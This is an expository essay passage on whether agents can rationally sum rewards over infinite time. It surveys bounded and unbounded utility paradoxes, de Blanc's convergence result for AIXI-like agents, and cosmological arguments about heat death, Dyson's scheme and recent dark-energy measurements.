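Expected utility can also be infinite over a short period. In the St Petersburg gamble, a casino tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and pays $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the expected payment, so the expected payment is infinite. But if an agent lives forever on rewards between 0 and 1, with γ = 0.9, its expected discounted total is at most 10, whatever the probabilities. The problem therefore comes from combining unbounded utility with uncertainty, and an infinite lifetime is neither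 necessary nor sufficient for it.

A known maximum lifespan makes the expected total in the doubling example finite, but the agent can still give too much weight to very unlikely outcomes. If the agent cannot live past step 100, its expected total is 100, and half of that comes from steps it has less than a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of reaching.

### Axioms that imply a bound

The unintended bound on utility in Koopmans's theorem arises because the agent has to rank every stream. Suppose utility has no upper limit and γ is 0.9. Then some stream has a first outcome with a utility of at least 1, a second with at least 1/0.9, a third with at least 1/0.81, and so on. Each outcome adds at least 1 to the discounted sum, so this stream is better than any constant stream. But constant-equivalence requires it to be exactly as good as some constant stream. So either utility has an upper limit or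 the agent does not rank this stream.

The statistician Leonard Savage had met the same difficulty in 1954, when he derived expected utility from preferences between acts. In his theory, an act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. He imposed his axioms on all acts, and Peter Fishburn later discovered that these axioms imply that utility is bounded. Savage acknowledged this in a footnote to the second edition of his book.

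The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms allow unbounded utility as long as each lottery has finitely many outcomes. If the agent must also rank the St Petersburg gamble by its expected value, continuity fails. Any chance of playing the gamble, however small, has infinite expected value, so no mixture of the gamble and $0 is exactly as good as $10.

One remedy is to let the agent rank fewer options. Admitting only streams with a finite discounted sum would be circular, because the theorem is supposed to derive the sum from the ranking. Bleichrodt and colleagues avoid this by testing streams against two conditions defined only in terms of preferences, constant-equivalence and tail robustness. The modeller may add any streams that pass to those that eventually become constant. *Utility need not be bounded*, a forum post, applies a similar approach to Savage's axioms and admits the better-behaved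 infinite games.

This remedy suits a saver who knows her income cannot grow by more than 5 per cent a year. It works less well for an agent that is unsure how fast its rewards could grow, because one of its options may be a lottery that the modeller has excluded.

### An agent that considers every computable environment

Some theoretical agents exclude almost nothing. Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent that can learn in any environment a computer could simulate, compares policies by their expected utility across all such environments. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, proved that agents of this kind cannot use an unbounded utility function to choose between policies. At each step his agent acts and then receives a perception from its environment. He makes four main assumptions:

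- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable environment, meaning every rule for turning actions into perceptions that a program could carry out.
- These probabilities do not shrink too fast. If someone lists all the programs, a computable formula gives a positive lower limit for the probability of each environment on the list. The formula could, for example, halve the limit with each new program.
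- Utility depends only on the sequence of perceptions.
- Utility is unbounded in a way that a program can exploit. For any number, a program can find a finite run of perceptions that guarantees a utility at least that high.

De Blanc calls the third assumption perhaps the most philosophically questionable. He compares it to assuming that a person cares about her perceptions of her family and friends rather than the people themselves.

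The proof uses programs that print a number and stop. As n grows, the largest number printed by any of the first n programs repeatedly overtakes every function that a computer can calculate. For each program, there is an environment that first shows the agent everything it has already seen, then runs the program, and then shows perceptions that guarantee a utility at least as high as the number printed. Describing this environment takes only the program and some fixed instructions, so its probability shrinks no faster than a computable function. Infinitely many of these environments therefore have utilities high enough to offset their low probabilities, and each adds at least 1 to the expected utility.

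Learning does not help, because these environments are consistent with all the evidence so far. Nor does a better policy, because the environments do not respond to the agent's actions. If a single reward could be arbitrarily large, discounting would not help either, because an environment could give an enormous reward at the next step.

If utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If it has no lower limit, every expected utility is minus infinity or undefined. If it has neither limit, every expected utility is undefined. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) had earlier shown that expected utility converges for a computable utility function if and only if the function is bounded.

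Dropping any of the theorem's assumptions can avoid its conclusion. An agent might care about more than its perceptions, in which case its expected utility may or may not be finite. It might consider fewer environments. It might have a utility function that no program can compute. De Blanc's example is an agent that values a sequence of perceptions by the length of the shortest program that produces it. This utility is unbounded, but its expected value is finite. He suggests that bounding utility may be the simplest solution.

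### A lottery that is better than itself

Someone might blame de Blanc's result on his agent's very broad beliefs. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI safety, derived a contradiction without assuming anything about beliefs or even a utility function. In *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (Christiano, 2022), he shows that no preference between lotteries satisfies these three conditions:

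- Antisymmetry: the agent never prefers A to B and also B to A.
- Unbounded utilities: there is a baseline outcome and an endless sequence of other outcomes, each more than twice as good as the one before. This means that the agent would give up any outcome in the sequence for a coin toss between the next one and the baseline.
- Dominance: if the agent replaces every prize in a lottery with something better and keeps the probabilities the same, the new lottery is better. This holds even if there are infinitely many prizes.

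The conditions do not require the agent to be able to compare every pair of lotteries, and they do not include transitivity.

For example, the conflict arises for an agent that values prizes of 0, 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on at face value and faces the lottery in the first two columns below.

| Prize | Probability | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | Coin toss between 0 and 1 |
| 1 | 1/4 | Coin toss between 0 and 3 |
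| 3 | 1/8 | Coin toss between 0 and 9 |
| 9 | 1/16 | Coin toss between 0 and 27 |
| … | … | … |

Every replacement is an improvement, so by dominance the new lottery is better than the old one. But the new lottery pays 1 with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, 3 with probability 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, and so on, which leaves probability 1/2 for 0. The old lottery has the same prizes with the same probabilities, so the agent prefers the lottery to itself, which violates antisymmetry.

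If outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good, a weaker form of dominance is enough for a contradiction. It requires only that if every lottery in a mixture is better than some outcome, the mixture is better than that outcome too, and likewise for worse. Suppose the prizes are 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. They add 0.5, −0.75, 1.125, −1.6875 and so on to the expected value. If the agent pairs the first prize with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, every pair is worse than receiving nothing. If it instead leaves the first prize alone and pairs the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on, every group is better than receiving nothing. The whole lottery is then both worse and better than receiving nothing.

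Christiano considers it easiest to give up unbounded utilities, but he points out that the condition describes what an agent wants, and an agent may simply want such things. He suggests that anyone who keeps it should stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty. Several readers objected that the trouble comes only from lotteries without a finite expected utility, so an agent may have unbounded utilities if it considers extreme outcomes improbable enough. This is the earlier remedy of ranking fewer options. Christiano replied that his own beliefs about how many happy people the universe might contain already behave like the St Petersburg gamble. (Another possible reply, that nobody could pay out such a bet, is a claim about physics.)

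### Two tickets for the same gamble

In *Infinite Prospects*, the philosophers Russell and Isaacs (2020) defend a dominance principle for infinitely many prizes, which may seem less secure than the same principle for two or three. They do so by showing what happens to someone who violates it. Their character Lin values every extra dollar equally. She ranks gambles with finitely many outcomes by their expected value, and she prefers one gamble to another if it is sure to do at least as well and might do better.

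A St Petersburg gamble that paid nothing if it lasted more than n tosses would be worth n dollars to Lin. The full gamble is better than each of these shortened versions, so it is worth more than any finite sum. But it always pays a finite sum, so it is worth less than anything she values above all finite sums. So no outcome is exactly as good as the gamble, and adding infinite numbers to Lin's utility scale would not change this.

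Suppose Lin owns ticket A for a St Petersburg gamble. A stranger across town offers her $100 and ticket B, for a separate gamble of the same kind, in exchange for A. The trip costs $50. Lin sets out, expecting to finish with B and an extra $50. When she arrives, she learns that B has won $16. Ticket A is worth more than $116 to her, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have kept A whatever B had won, and she could have worked this out before she left.

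Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. The principle applies when the possibilities are divided into events, possibly infinitely many, that each have a positive probability. If B is at least as good as A given each event, B must be at least as good overall, and strictly better if it is strictly better given any of the events. Whatever the amount, Lin prefers B once she knows what A has won and prefers A once she knows what B has won, so the principle would require her to prefer each ticket to the other.

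Savage's Sure Thing Principle is the same rule for finitely many events. People who violate it can also end up with plans that are certain to be worse than an available alternative, pay to avoid information, and reject advice from a better-informed friend who shares their goals. Russell and Isaacs argue that anyone who accepts Savage's rule for these reasons should accept the infinite one too. Some philosophers reply that rationality does not require choices at different times to be consistent with each other. That reply weakens the case for both rules equally, so it gives no reason to accept only one of them.

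The principle also has a version for lotteries, an independence axiom for infinite mixtures. Suppose a lottery X is better than each of its prizes, as the St Petersburg gamble is. X is a mixture of its prizes and also a mixture of copies of itself. Each copy is better than the matching prize, so the axiom implies that X is better than itself, which is a contradiction. One can construct such a lottery from any endless sequence of prospects, each at least twice as good as the last, so an agent that satisfies the axiom cannot have such a sequence in its ranking. Russell and Isaacs call the absence of such sequences Limitedness.

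Limitedness permits some preferences that no bounded utility function can represent. Suppose Maggie prefers any extra chance of going to the aquarium, however small, to any extra chance of going to the park. No real-valued utility function fits her preferences, but they satisfy Limitedness. Russell and Isaacs show that the axiom permits exactly those preferences that an ordered list of bounded utilities can represent. The agent compares expected values on the first utility and uses the later ones only to break ties. It can therefore give today's happiness absolute priority over tomorrow's, tomorrow's over the next day's, and so on forever. It can't give each day absolute priority over the day before, because then no day would come first on the list. If the agent also satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern continuity axiom, a single bounded utility function represents its preferences.

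### What a bound costs

Once an agent with bounded utility is near the bound, even a huge improvement adds almost nothing to its utility. Suppose an agent values each year of life equally before applying a discount factor of 0.99 per year, and scales the sum so that living forever is worth 1. Living for 500 years is worth about 0.993, while a 99 per cent chance of living for a million years, with a 1 per cent chance of dying at once, is worth 0.990, so the agent chooses the 500 years. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call such attitudes timid and say they tend to require extreme risk aversion, which they consider implausible.

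The philosopher Vann McGee objected that if utility is bounded, a person would give up a thousand years of utter happiness, starting far enough in the future, to get a Snickers bar today. For the agent in the example, if the bar is worth a thousandth of a good year, the happiness would have to start about 1,150 years from now. The objection assumes that the bar adds the same utility whatever the future holds, as it does in a discounted sum.

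Another example, from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, does not need this assumption. Their Methuselah would give up a guaranteed dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, if the extension were long enough. His preferences seem perfectly coherent, but a bounded utility function cannot represent them, because it makes a small enough chance of any extension, however long, worth less than the dollar.

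Beckstead and Thomas also object that a timid agent's choices can depend on remote events it cannot affect. If the value of an extra happy life falls as the number of happy lives rises, a decision about a risky rescue may depend on how many people were happy in ancient Egypt. A discounted sum of bounded rewards avoids this problem because separability makes the past irrelevant to choices about the future. It does so by giving the distant future very little weight, which McGee objects to.

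Unbounded utility causes problems even when every expected value is finite. It leads to what Russell calls Fanaticism in *On two arguments for fanaticism*: for every good outcome, some tiny chance of an enormous good is better. An agent with such preferences would give up a long and happy life for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a sufficiently long one.

Goodsell (2023), in *Unbounded Utility*, and others defend unbounded utility. McGee constructed a series of bets, discussed in the blog post *Trust in Bayes*, that an agent with unbounded utility would accept even though together they guarantee a loss. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne reply that when there are infinitely many plans, every plan may be worse than some other, so choosing a worse one need not be irrational. The waiting problem had the same structure. But Russell and Isaacs point out that this defence does not help Lin. She could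 have stayed at home, and no other plan available to her was sure to do better.

Russell and Isaacs admit that Methuselah's preferences seem fine to them and that they are unsure what to conclude. But their argument shows that an agent like Methuselah cannot apply ordinary expected-utility theory to every lottery. A modeller who uses an expected sum of rewards relies on that theory, so they must limit either the rewards or the lotteries.

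### Which infinite sums are safe

An infinite sum gives every policy a finite expected value, whatever the agent believes, if the rewards are bounded and the weights have a finite total. If every reward lies between −M and M and the weights add up to W, the total for every stream lies between −MW and MW, and so does the expected value. With a constant discount factor γ, W is 1/(1 − γ). Weights of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on also have a finite total, about 1.64, but weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do not.

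These two conditions also make the sum continuous, which means that changes confined to the distant future have little effect on it. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which extends AIXI to utility functions other than a sum of rewards, requires continuity to ensure that a best policy exists. It gives an undiscounted example with no best policy, which works like the waiting problem.

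An agent needs both conditions to be able to evaluate every stream and every lottery. A constant reward of 1 has an infinite sum if the total weight is infinite, and a single step can contain a St Petersburg gamble if rewards are unbounded. A modeller who cannot bound the rewards has to check for each problem that the expected sizes of the rewards, multiplied by their weights, add up to a finite number. The life with doubling rewards passes this test with γ = 0.9 and fails it with γ = 1. But the test depends on the agent's beliefs, so an agent that passes it today may fail tomorrow if it starts to believe that rewards might triple.

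## The objection that the universe is finite

With bounded rewards, a discounted sum always has a finite total, but it also has no last term, and nothing in the known universe seems able to go on forever. Physicists expect the stars to burn out and the supply of usable energy to run down, a state they call heat death. Many people therefore object that no rational agent should add up rewards without end. Their argument runs like this:

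1. An agent can reach only a finite region of the universe.
2. That region holds a finite amount of energy and has only finitely many distinguishable states.
3. So no agent can collect infinitely many rewards.
4. A rational agent's utility should cover only physically possible histories.
5. So a rational agent should not sum rewards over infinite time.

We don't need cosmology to show that an individual person's future is finite, because she will be dead in a century or so. Cosmology matters for agents that could last much longer, such as a civilisation or a machine that repairs itself.

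### How far an agent can reach

The expansion of the universe is speeding up, and astronomers call the unknown cause dark energy. In the simplest theory, each cubic metre of space always contains the same amount of it, which physicists represent by a number called the cosmological constant.

If dark energy is constant, the expansion of space prevents light emitted today from ever reaching places beyond a certain distance, called the cosmological event horizon. A signal that an agent sends today will never reach anything beyond this horizon, and nothing that happens there from now on can affect the agent. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (Krauss and Starkman, 2000) puts the horizon about 18 billion light years away. Galaxies outside our supercluster will drift towards it and fade from view. In a little over two trillion years, the expansion will have stretched their light to wavelengths longer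 than the horizon is wide. Any agent that still exists will then have only the matter and energy of the local supercluster to live on.

The claim about finitely many states rests on entropy, which measures on a logarithmic scale how many ways a system's smallest parts can be arranged. Egan and Lineweaver (2009) calculated in *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe* that the event horizon has an entropy of about 2.6 × 10¹²², in units of Boltzmann's constant, and that everything inside it has only about 10¹⁰³. *A New Census of the Universe's Entropy* (2024) treats the horizon's entropy as an upper limit on what the universe can contain. If that is right, and if a horizon's entropy counts states in this way, the number of distinguishable states within reach is finite, roughly a 1 followed by 10¹²² zeros. No experiment has tested whether a horizon's entropy does count states.

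The horizon also has a temperature, which is about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin by Krauss and Starkman's formula if the horizon is 18 billion light years away. The radiation left over from the Big Bang is now at 2.7 kelvin and would take more than a trillion years to cool that far. Nothing can stay colder than the horizon without a refrigerator, which uses energy.

### Endless thought on a finite store of energy

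A finite store of energy limits an agent to finitely many rewards only if each reward uses at least some fixed amount. If the first thought used one unit of energy and each later thought used half as much as the one before, two units would be enough for infinitely many thoughts, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2.

In *Time without end*, the physicist Freeman Dyson (1979) looked for a way to achieve this. He assumed that consciousness depends on how matter is arranged and not on the kind of matter, so living things could move into colder and colder bodies. He also assumed that a copy of a creature at half the temperature would think half as fast and use a quarter of the power. Each thought would then use half as much energy.

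The difficulty is getting rid of waste heat. The power that a creature needs falls with the square of its temperature, but the most it can radiate falls with the cube, so below a certain temperature it can no longer cool itself. Dyson's solution was hibernation. The creature wakes for a smaller and smaller fraction of the time and goes on radiating heat while it sleeps. In his worked example, the temperature and the waking fraction both fall in proportion to the 3/8 power of the universe's age. When the universe is 10,000 times as old as it is now, the figures are as follows:

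| Quantity | Compared with today |
|---|---|
| Temperature | 1/32 |
| Fraction of time awake | 1/32 |
| Average rate of thought | 1/1,000 |
| Average power used | 1/32,000 |
| Total subjective time so far | 10 times as much |

Each further tenfold increase in subjective time requires the universe to become 10,000 times older, but subjective time has no upper limit. Power use falls so quickly that the total energy used is finite. Dyson estimated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could live forever on about as much energy as the Sun radiates in eight hours.

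He also wanted the society to remember its past and called immortality with a finite memory "highly unsatisfactory". A digital memory can't grow forever because it would need ever more atoms, but an analogue memory might. It could store information in a quantity such as the angle between two stars, which an observer could measure more and more precisely as the universe expands.

Dyson devised his scheme before anyone knew that the expansion of the universe was accelerating. Krauss and Starkman replied that constant dark energy defeats it, because a creature can't cool below the temperature of the horizon. The energy needed for each thought then stops falling, so a finite store of energy allows only finitely many thoughts. The number could still be very large. At 2 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, a computation takes about 3 × 10⁻⁵³ joules, so one joule would allow about 3 × 10⁵² of them. According to *The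 Beginning and the End* (2013), which cites Dyson himself, the scheme does not work if the acceleration continues.

Krauss and Starkman also argue that life would have to end in any expanding universe, even one without a horizon. Without a horizon, there might be infinite energy within reach, but a civilisation could gather only a finite amount of it. A collector's gravity can pull in matter only from a limited distance, and radiation thins out so quickly that a collector of fixed size receives only finitely many photons over the whole future. They argue that hibernation would not help either, because the alarm clock needs power and will eventually break while everyone who could repair it is asleep.

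They considered one more way out, a computer that never erases anything. Such a computer can in principle run on as little energy as one likes if it runs slowly enough. But a computer with finite memory eventually has to erase old data to make room for new, and erasing uses energy. They concluded that life cannot be eternal if it involves more than "eternal reshuffling of the same data".

*The Beginning and the End* reports that Dyson defended his core argument by replacing digital computers with analogue ones. That dispute is unresolved, and both sides rely on guesses about what consciousness requires. If dark energy is constant, though, the case against endless life is much stronger, and Dyson does not seem to have contested it. Krauss and Starkman estimate that the physical limits on a civilisation's lifetime are more than 10⁵⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰ years. They also leave open the far more speculative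 possibility that a civilisation could create new universes and send information into them.

### Whether dark energy is constant

The horizon and its temperature both depend on dark energy staying constant. If its density changes, the future could be quite different:

| Future of dark energy | Region within reach | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| It stays constant | Finite | Endless |
| It fades away fast enough | May grow without limit | Endless |
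| It becomes negative | Finite | Finite: the universe collapses in a Big Crunch |
| It grows without limit | Shrinks to nothing | Finite: a Big Rip tears everything apart |

*Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026) treats three basic scenarios as left open by recent observations, namely the Big Rip, the Big Crunch and a future with neither. *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016) notes that some models with changing dark energy have no event horizon. The claim that an agent can reach only a finite region is therefore a prediction of the standard model of cosmology, and astronomers now have some evidence against that model.

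Most of the evidence that dark energy may have changed over time comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona. The early universe left a characteristic distance in the spacing of galaxies. Astronomers can work out how fast the universe was expanding at different epochs by measuring how large this distance appears at each one. The DESI team reported signs of such a change in March 2025.

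Physicists express the strength of such evidence in standard deviations, written σ. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a discrepancy of 3.2σ about once in 700 attempts, and one of 4.2σ about once in 37,000. Physicists normally claim a discovery only at 5σ. The Czech news article *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě* gives the discrepancy as 2.3σ for the DESI data alone and 3.1σ when those data are combined with measurements of the radiation left over from the Big Bang. Adding measurements of supernovae (exploding stars) gives between 2.8σ and 4.2σ, depending on the supernova catalogue used.

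The Dark Energy Survey has since recalibrated the supernova data behind the highest figure, which reduced the discrepancy from 4.2σ to 3.2σ, according to *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026). Two other supernova catalogues now give 3.2σ and 3.4σ. In *Study of dynamical dark energy*, Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026) tried five formulas for how dark energy might change and found discrepancies from 2.1σ to 3.7σ.

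The three results share the DESI data and so are not independent, which means that *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026) overstates their agreement when it describes the recalibrated figures as a unified consensus against constant dark energy. *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (2026) calls the evidence "a dataset-dependent indication rather than a settled discovery". It says that an error of a few hundredths of a magnitude in the relative brightness of near and distant supernovae could look like changing dark energy. *The Status of Single Scalar Field Dark Energy* (2026) describes one analysis that found no evidence of change. In November 2026, Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* reported that the final results of the Dark Energy Survey do not quite fit the standard theory either. DESI's full five-year analysis, expected in 2027, should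 help settle the question.

Even if dark energy is weakening, the universe need not collapse, because a collapse would require dark energy to become negative. Lea (2026), in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*, reported in June that the expansion is still speeding up, and Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, calls a Big Crunch a remote possibility.

Luu, Qiu and Tye (2025) nevertheless calculate a date for the end of the universe in *The Lifespan of our Universe*. They assume that dark energy consists of a cosmological constant and the energy of a hypothetical particle field, the axion. The axion's energy is falling, so if the constant is negative, it will eventually dominate and make the universe contract. With the values that best fit the data, the expansion stops about 11 billion years from now and the universe ends in about 20 billion years,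 at an age of 33.3 billion years.

This figure is much less certain than its decimal place suggests. If Luu and colleagues use the average of the values that fit the data instead of the best fit, the lifespan rises to 40.3 billion years. The data are also consistent with a constant of zero, in which case the expansion never stops. They used the supernova data from before the recalibration, and they stress that the result depends on both the observations and their model being right.

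A universe with a finite lifespan might still allow infinitely many steps, because a step in the model need not last a fixed time. *The Beginning and the End* describes the omega-point theory, in which a collapsing universe supplies unlimited energy and memory and its inhabitants complete infinitely many computations before the end. Dyson had reached the opposite conclusion, that living things in a collapsing universe could not speed up enough to fit an infinite subjective time into the time remaining.

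### Finitely many states and endlessly many steps

Even if the standard model is right and an agent can reach only finitely many states, it could still collect infinitely many rewards. For example, a lamp that keeps switching itself on and off has only two states. If the reward is 1 whenever the lamp is on and 0 otherwise, the reward stream is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on forever. Blackwell's theorem about patient agents also assumes finitely many states, and the agents it covers receive infinitely many rewards.

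A finite number of states does limit variety. If there are N states, at least one must occur twice in any N + 1 steps, and if each state determines the next, the sequence between the two occurrences then repeats forever. The agent can't have an endless series of new experiences or remember an ever-longer past. Someone who believes that exact repetition adds no value could therefore argue that the agent's total is finite. But that belief is about what is worth having, and physics can't support it. It is also incompatible with separability, because the reward for an experience would depend on whether the agent had had it before.

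People cite physics to argue that the universe has only finitely many states, and so object to infinite sums. If they are right about the states, and reward depends only on the present state, then there are finitely many possible rewards. Rewards are therefore bounded, which removes the worst mathematical problem with an infinite discounted sum, that it might diverge.

Real lamps eventually stop working. Krauss and Starkman argue that random quantum events will eventually destroy any structure made of finitely many particles. The objection therefore needs the premise that no agent persists forever, and it could drop the premise about finitely many states.

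Whether an agent can last forever depends on how its chance of breaking down changes over time. If the chance is at least one in a trillion every year, the agent is certain to break down eventually. But if the chance falls fast enough, the agent may survive forever. For example, if the chance is 1/4 in the first period, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on, the probability of never breaking down is one half. The agent would have to keep making itself more robust, and Krauss and Starkman deny that it could do so without limit using finitely many particles. If they are right, every agent will eventually break down, although nobody can name a date by which all of them will have done so.

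Heat death may not settle the question either. If empty space lasts forever and its contents fluctuate at random, any arrangement of matter may eventually form by chance, including a working brain with a full set of memories. Physicists call a brain formed this way a Boltzmann brain. Copies of the agent might then keep appearing, and anyone using the model would have to decide whether the copies' rewards count as the agent's own.

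### A finite life inside an endless sum

Rewards can be summed over infinite time even if no agent lives forever. A modeller can give an agent a reward of 0 at every step after its death. The sum then still has infinitely many terms, but only finitely many of them differ from zero. Using an infinite sum therefore doesn't commit anyone to believing that an agent will collect infinitely many rewards.

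This solution makes the zero of the reward scale matter. Suppose that, without discounting, one life gives a reward of 1 at each of ten steps and another gives a reward of 3 at each of three steps. The first is better, by 10 to 9. If the modeller lowers every reward during life by 1, the totals become 0 and 6, and the second is better. For agents that never die, the same change would lower every discounted sum by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged. Koopmans's axioms don't fix the zero, so the modeller has to decide separately how good a step of life must be to be better than no step at all.

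### Preferences about impossible histories

It is also unclear why utility should cover only physically possible histories. People have preferences about things they know cannot happen. A widow may be certain her husband will never come back and still wish he would. If a physicist convinced her that the universe will end, she would change her expectations but would have no obvious reason to change her mind about whether a longer future would have been better.

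Expected-utility theory separates an agent's beliefs about physics, which affect its probabilities, from its wants, which determine its utilities. If the agent assigns a history zero probability, that history adds nothing to any option's expected utility, provided the history's utility is finite. With bounded rewards and discounting, an endless history has finite utility, so including it does no harm.

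A milder version of the premise, that an agent may rank impossible histories but does not have to, is more plausible. If it is true, it weakens the argument that rationality requires the infinite sum, because Koopmans's and Epstein's theorems apply only to agents that rank endless streams. Pitis's chess player could refuse to rank them on these grounds. But an agent may still choose to rank these streams, so the milder premise shows at most that the infinite sum is optional.

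The philosopher Richard Jeffrey made a similar objection to the St Petersburg gamble, in which the prize doubles with every toss. In *The Logic of Decision*, he argued that anyone who offers this gamble is a liar, because nobody has unlimited money. If the casino has about $1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰ dollars) and pays out all of it whenever it owes more, the gamble has an expected value of only $41.

Jeffrey's argument is good practical advice, but it doesn't solve the theoretical problem. If utility is proportional to money and the agent gives even a one-in-a-billion chance to the bank being unlimited, the expected value is infinite again. To avoid this, Jeffrey would have to insist that the probability is exactly zero. The prizes could also be something other than money, such as days of life or units of pleasure, but the physics of a finite universe may limit those too.

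Besides, the paradox concerns what the agent's preferences imply. If Lin's willingness to give up any finite sum for a genuine St Petersburg gamble seems absurd, it is still absurd if nobody will ever offer the gamble. Christiano's lottery that is better than itself shows that certain preferences contradict each other, and they do so even if no casino could fund the lottery.

### A small chance of an endless future

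An agent that is unsure about physics can't consider only possible histories, because it doesn't know which ones are possible. Dark energy may not be constant, and physicists may have other laws wrong, so it would be rash to give an endless future a probability of exactly zero.

The philosophers Christian Tarsney and Hayden Wilkinson defend this view in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* (2022). Longtermism is roughly the thesis that the best thing to do depends mainly on effects in the far future. They accept that heat death and the speed of light give us strong reason to think that we can affect only a finite part of the universe. But they list several hypotheses under which we could affect an infinite part of it. For example, our descendants might create new universes or find a way to carry out infinitely many computations in a finite time. None of this is established physics, but Tarsney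 and Wilkinson think that it deserves some probability above zero.

How much a small chance of living forever matters depends on whether the agent discounts future rewards. Suppose an agent is 99.9 per cent sure that it will live for exactly 1,000 steps and gives a 0.1 per cent chance to living forever, with a reward of 1 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9999, the first 1,000 steps contribute about 952 to its expected total, and the chance of an endless life adds about 9. The agent has a reason to include the infinite tail in its calculation, but the tail rarely changes which action it chooses.

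Without discounting, any increase in the chance of a rewarding endless life outweighs any finite reward. Suppose an agent can have either 1,000 steps with a reward of 1 each or 1,000 steps with no reward, and the second plan raises the chance of a rewarding endless life afterwards from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. The second plan has an infinite advantage. It would still have one if the first plan's reward were a billion per step, or if the chance rose by only one in a trillion. Tarsney and Wilkinson accept this priority for infinite improvements as part of any view that adds up value impartially and is neutral about risk. Others will take it as a good reason to discount, bound total utility or ignore very small probabilities.

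In online debates about infinite value, people often object that the universe will end in heat death. Others reply that the probability of this is less than 1, and still others respond that even if time is probably endless, there is some chance that it will stop. If time might stop at any moment, a reward of 1 at every step is never behind a reward of 1 at every second step and is usually ahead, so the agent should prefer it even though both totals are infinite if time never stops. This gives the agent a way to choose between two endless streams. But both still have infinite expected totals, so an undiscounted agent would give up any finite reward for the smallest chance of either.

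Another argument from these debates is that an agent of finite size and duration could never experience infinite utility, so the term "infinite utility" describes nothing. This is a fair criticism of undiscounted totals, but it doesn't apply to the discounted sum of bounded rewards, which is finite for every history.

Tarsney and Wilkinson also show that an agent who is certain that a universe has an infinite part can often ignore that part. They compare two outcomes by adding up the differences between them. If one stream is (0, 1, 1, 1, 1, …) and another is (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, …), the differences are −1, 1, 1 and then 0 forever, so the first stream is better by 1, although both totals are infinite. The rule applies only if adding the differences in any order gives the same answer.

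They extend the rule to uncertain outcomes by comparing probabilities. If two options give the same chances of each reward at every step after the millionth, the agent can ignore those steps, even if its choice determines what happens there. Suppose one option produces a distant reward if a fair coin lands heads, and the other produces it if the coin lands tails. The reward has a probability of one half either way, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer either option.

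They apply this to Boltzmann brains. Our choices may affect which of them appear after heat death, but we have no evidence about which choice would produce better ones, so the probabilities are the same for every option. An agent in an endless universe may therefore need to add up only the finitely many rewards it can predictably influence.

The rule can't rank some options. Suppose a choice raises the probability of an endless future from 50 to 51 per cent. If that future gives a reward of 1 at every step, the choice is clearly an improvement. But if the rewards are 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, the sum of the differences depends on the order in which they are added, so the rule can't rank the options. Tarsney and Wilkinson admit they don't know how common such cases are in practice.

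### Rejecting the sum or distrusting its tail

Someone who accepts that every agent will eventually stop existing might conclude that nobody should ever use an infinite sum. A weaker conclusion is that we should distrust any result that depends on the sum's infinite tail.

The strong conclusion would rule out idealisations that work well elsewhere. An engineer can find the magnetic field near the middle of a long straight wire by treating the wire as infinitely long. This makes the calculation much easier, and the answer is nearly right. Near the ends of the wire, the same method gives a wrong answer. A model with a false assumption can still be useful, but its user has to know where that assumption starts to matter.

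The end of the universe hardly matters for an agent that discounts future rewards. Suppose that the universe ends in 20 billion years, as Luu and colleagues estimate, and that the agent discounts by only one part in a billion per year. The years after the end then carry about two billionths of the total weight. Economists use much higher discount rates, which make that weight vanishingly small. But if the agent itself will end much sooner, the weight beyond its own last step may be large.

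The weak conclusion still holds after all of the replies above, and it leads to a practical test of whether a result changes when we change what happens after some distant date. In the earlier choice between a reward of 1 per step forever and a reward of 2 for ten steps, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 values the endless stream at 100. If the stream stops after 1,000 steps, its value is still about 99.996, and the agent makes the same choice.

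Some of the undiscounted results fail this test. The total benefit of Arrow's investment is infinite only because the benefits never stop. If each unit of sacrifice yields 0.001 units of utility per period, the total benefit exceeds the sacrifice only if the world lasts for more than 1,000 periods. Chichilnisky's rule favours keeping the forest because it gives weight to the long-run level of utility. If there is a last generation, however remote, and utility is 0 afterwards, every plan has a long-run level of 0, so this weight makes no difference. With a discount factor of 0.99, the rule then favours cutting down the forest.

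Even with discounting, some results about cooperation hold when a game has no last round but fail under any known deadline, however distant.

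## Endings at an unknown date

A robot will eventually break down and a person will die, but usually nobody knows when. The main defence of using an infinite sum in a finite world is that it can describe a finite life whose end is unknown.

### Discounting as a chance of ending

Suppose that an agent does not discount at all, so a reward counts the same whenever it arrives. After each step it continues to another step with probability γ, and otherwise it stops for good. Its expected total reward follows in four steps:

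1. The agent's life ends with step m if it continues m times and then stops. The probability of this is γᵐ(1 − γ).
2. The total reward of such a life is r₀ + r₁ + … + rₘ.
3. The reward rₙ belongs to every life that gets as far as step n. The agent gets that far if it continues n times, which has probability γⁿ.
4. So rₙ adds γⁿrₙ to the expected total.

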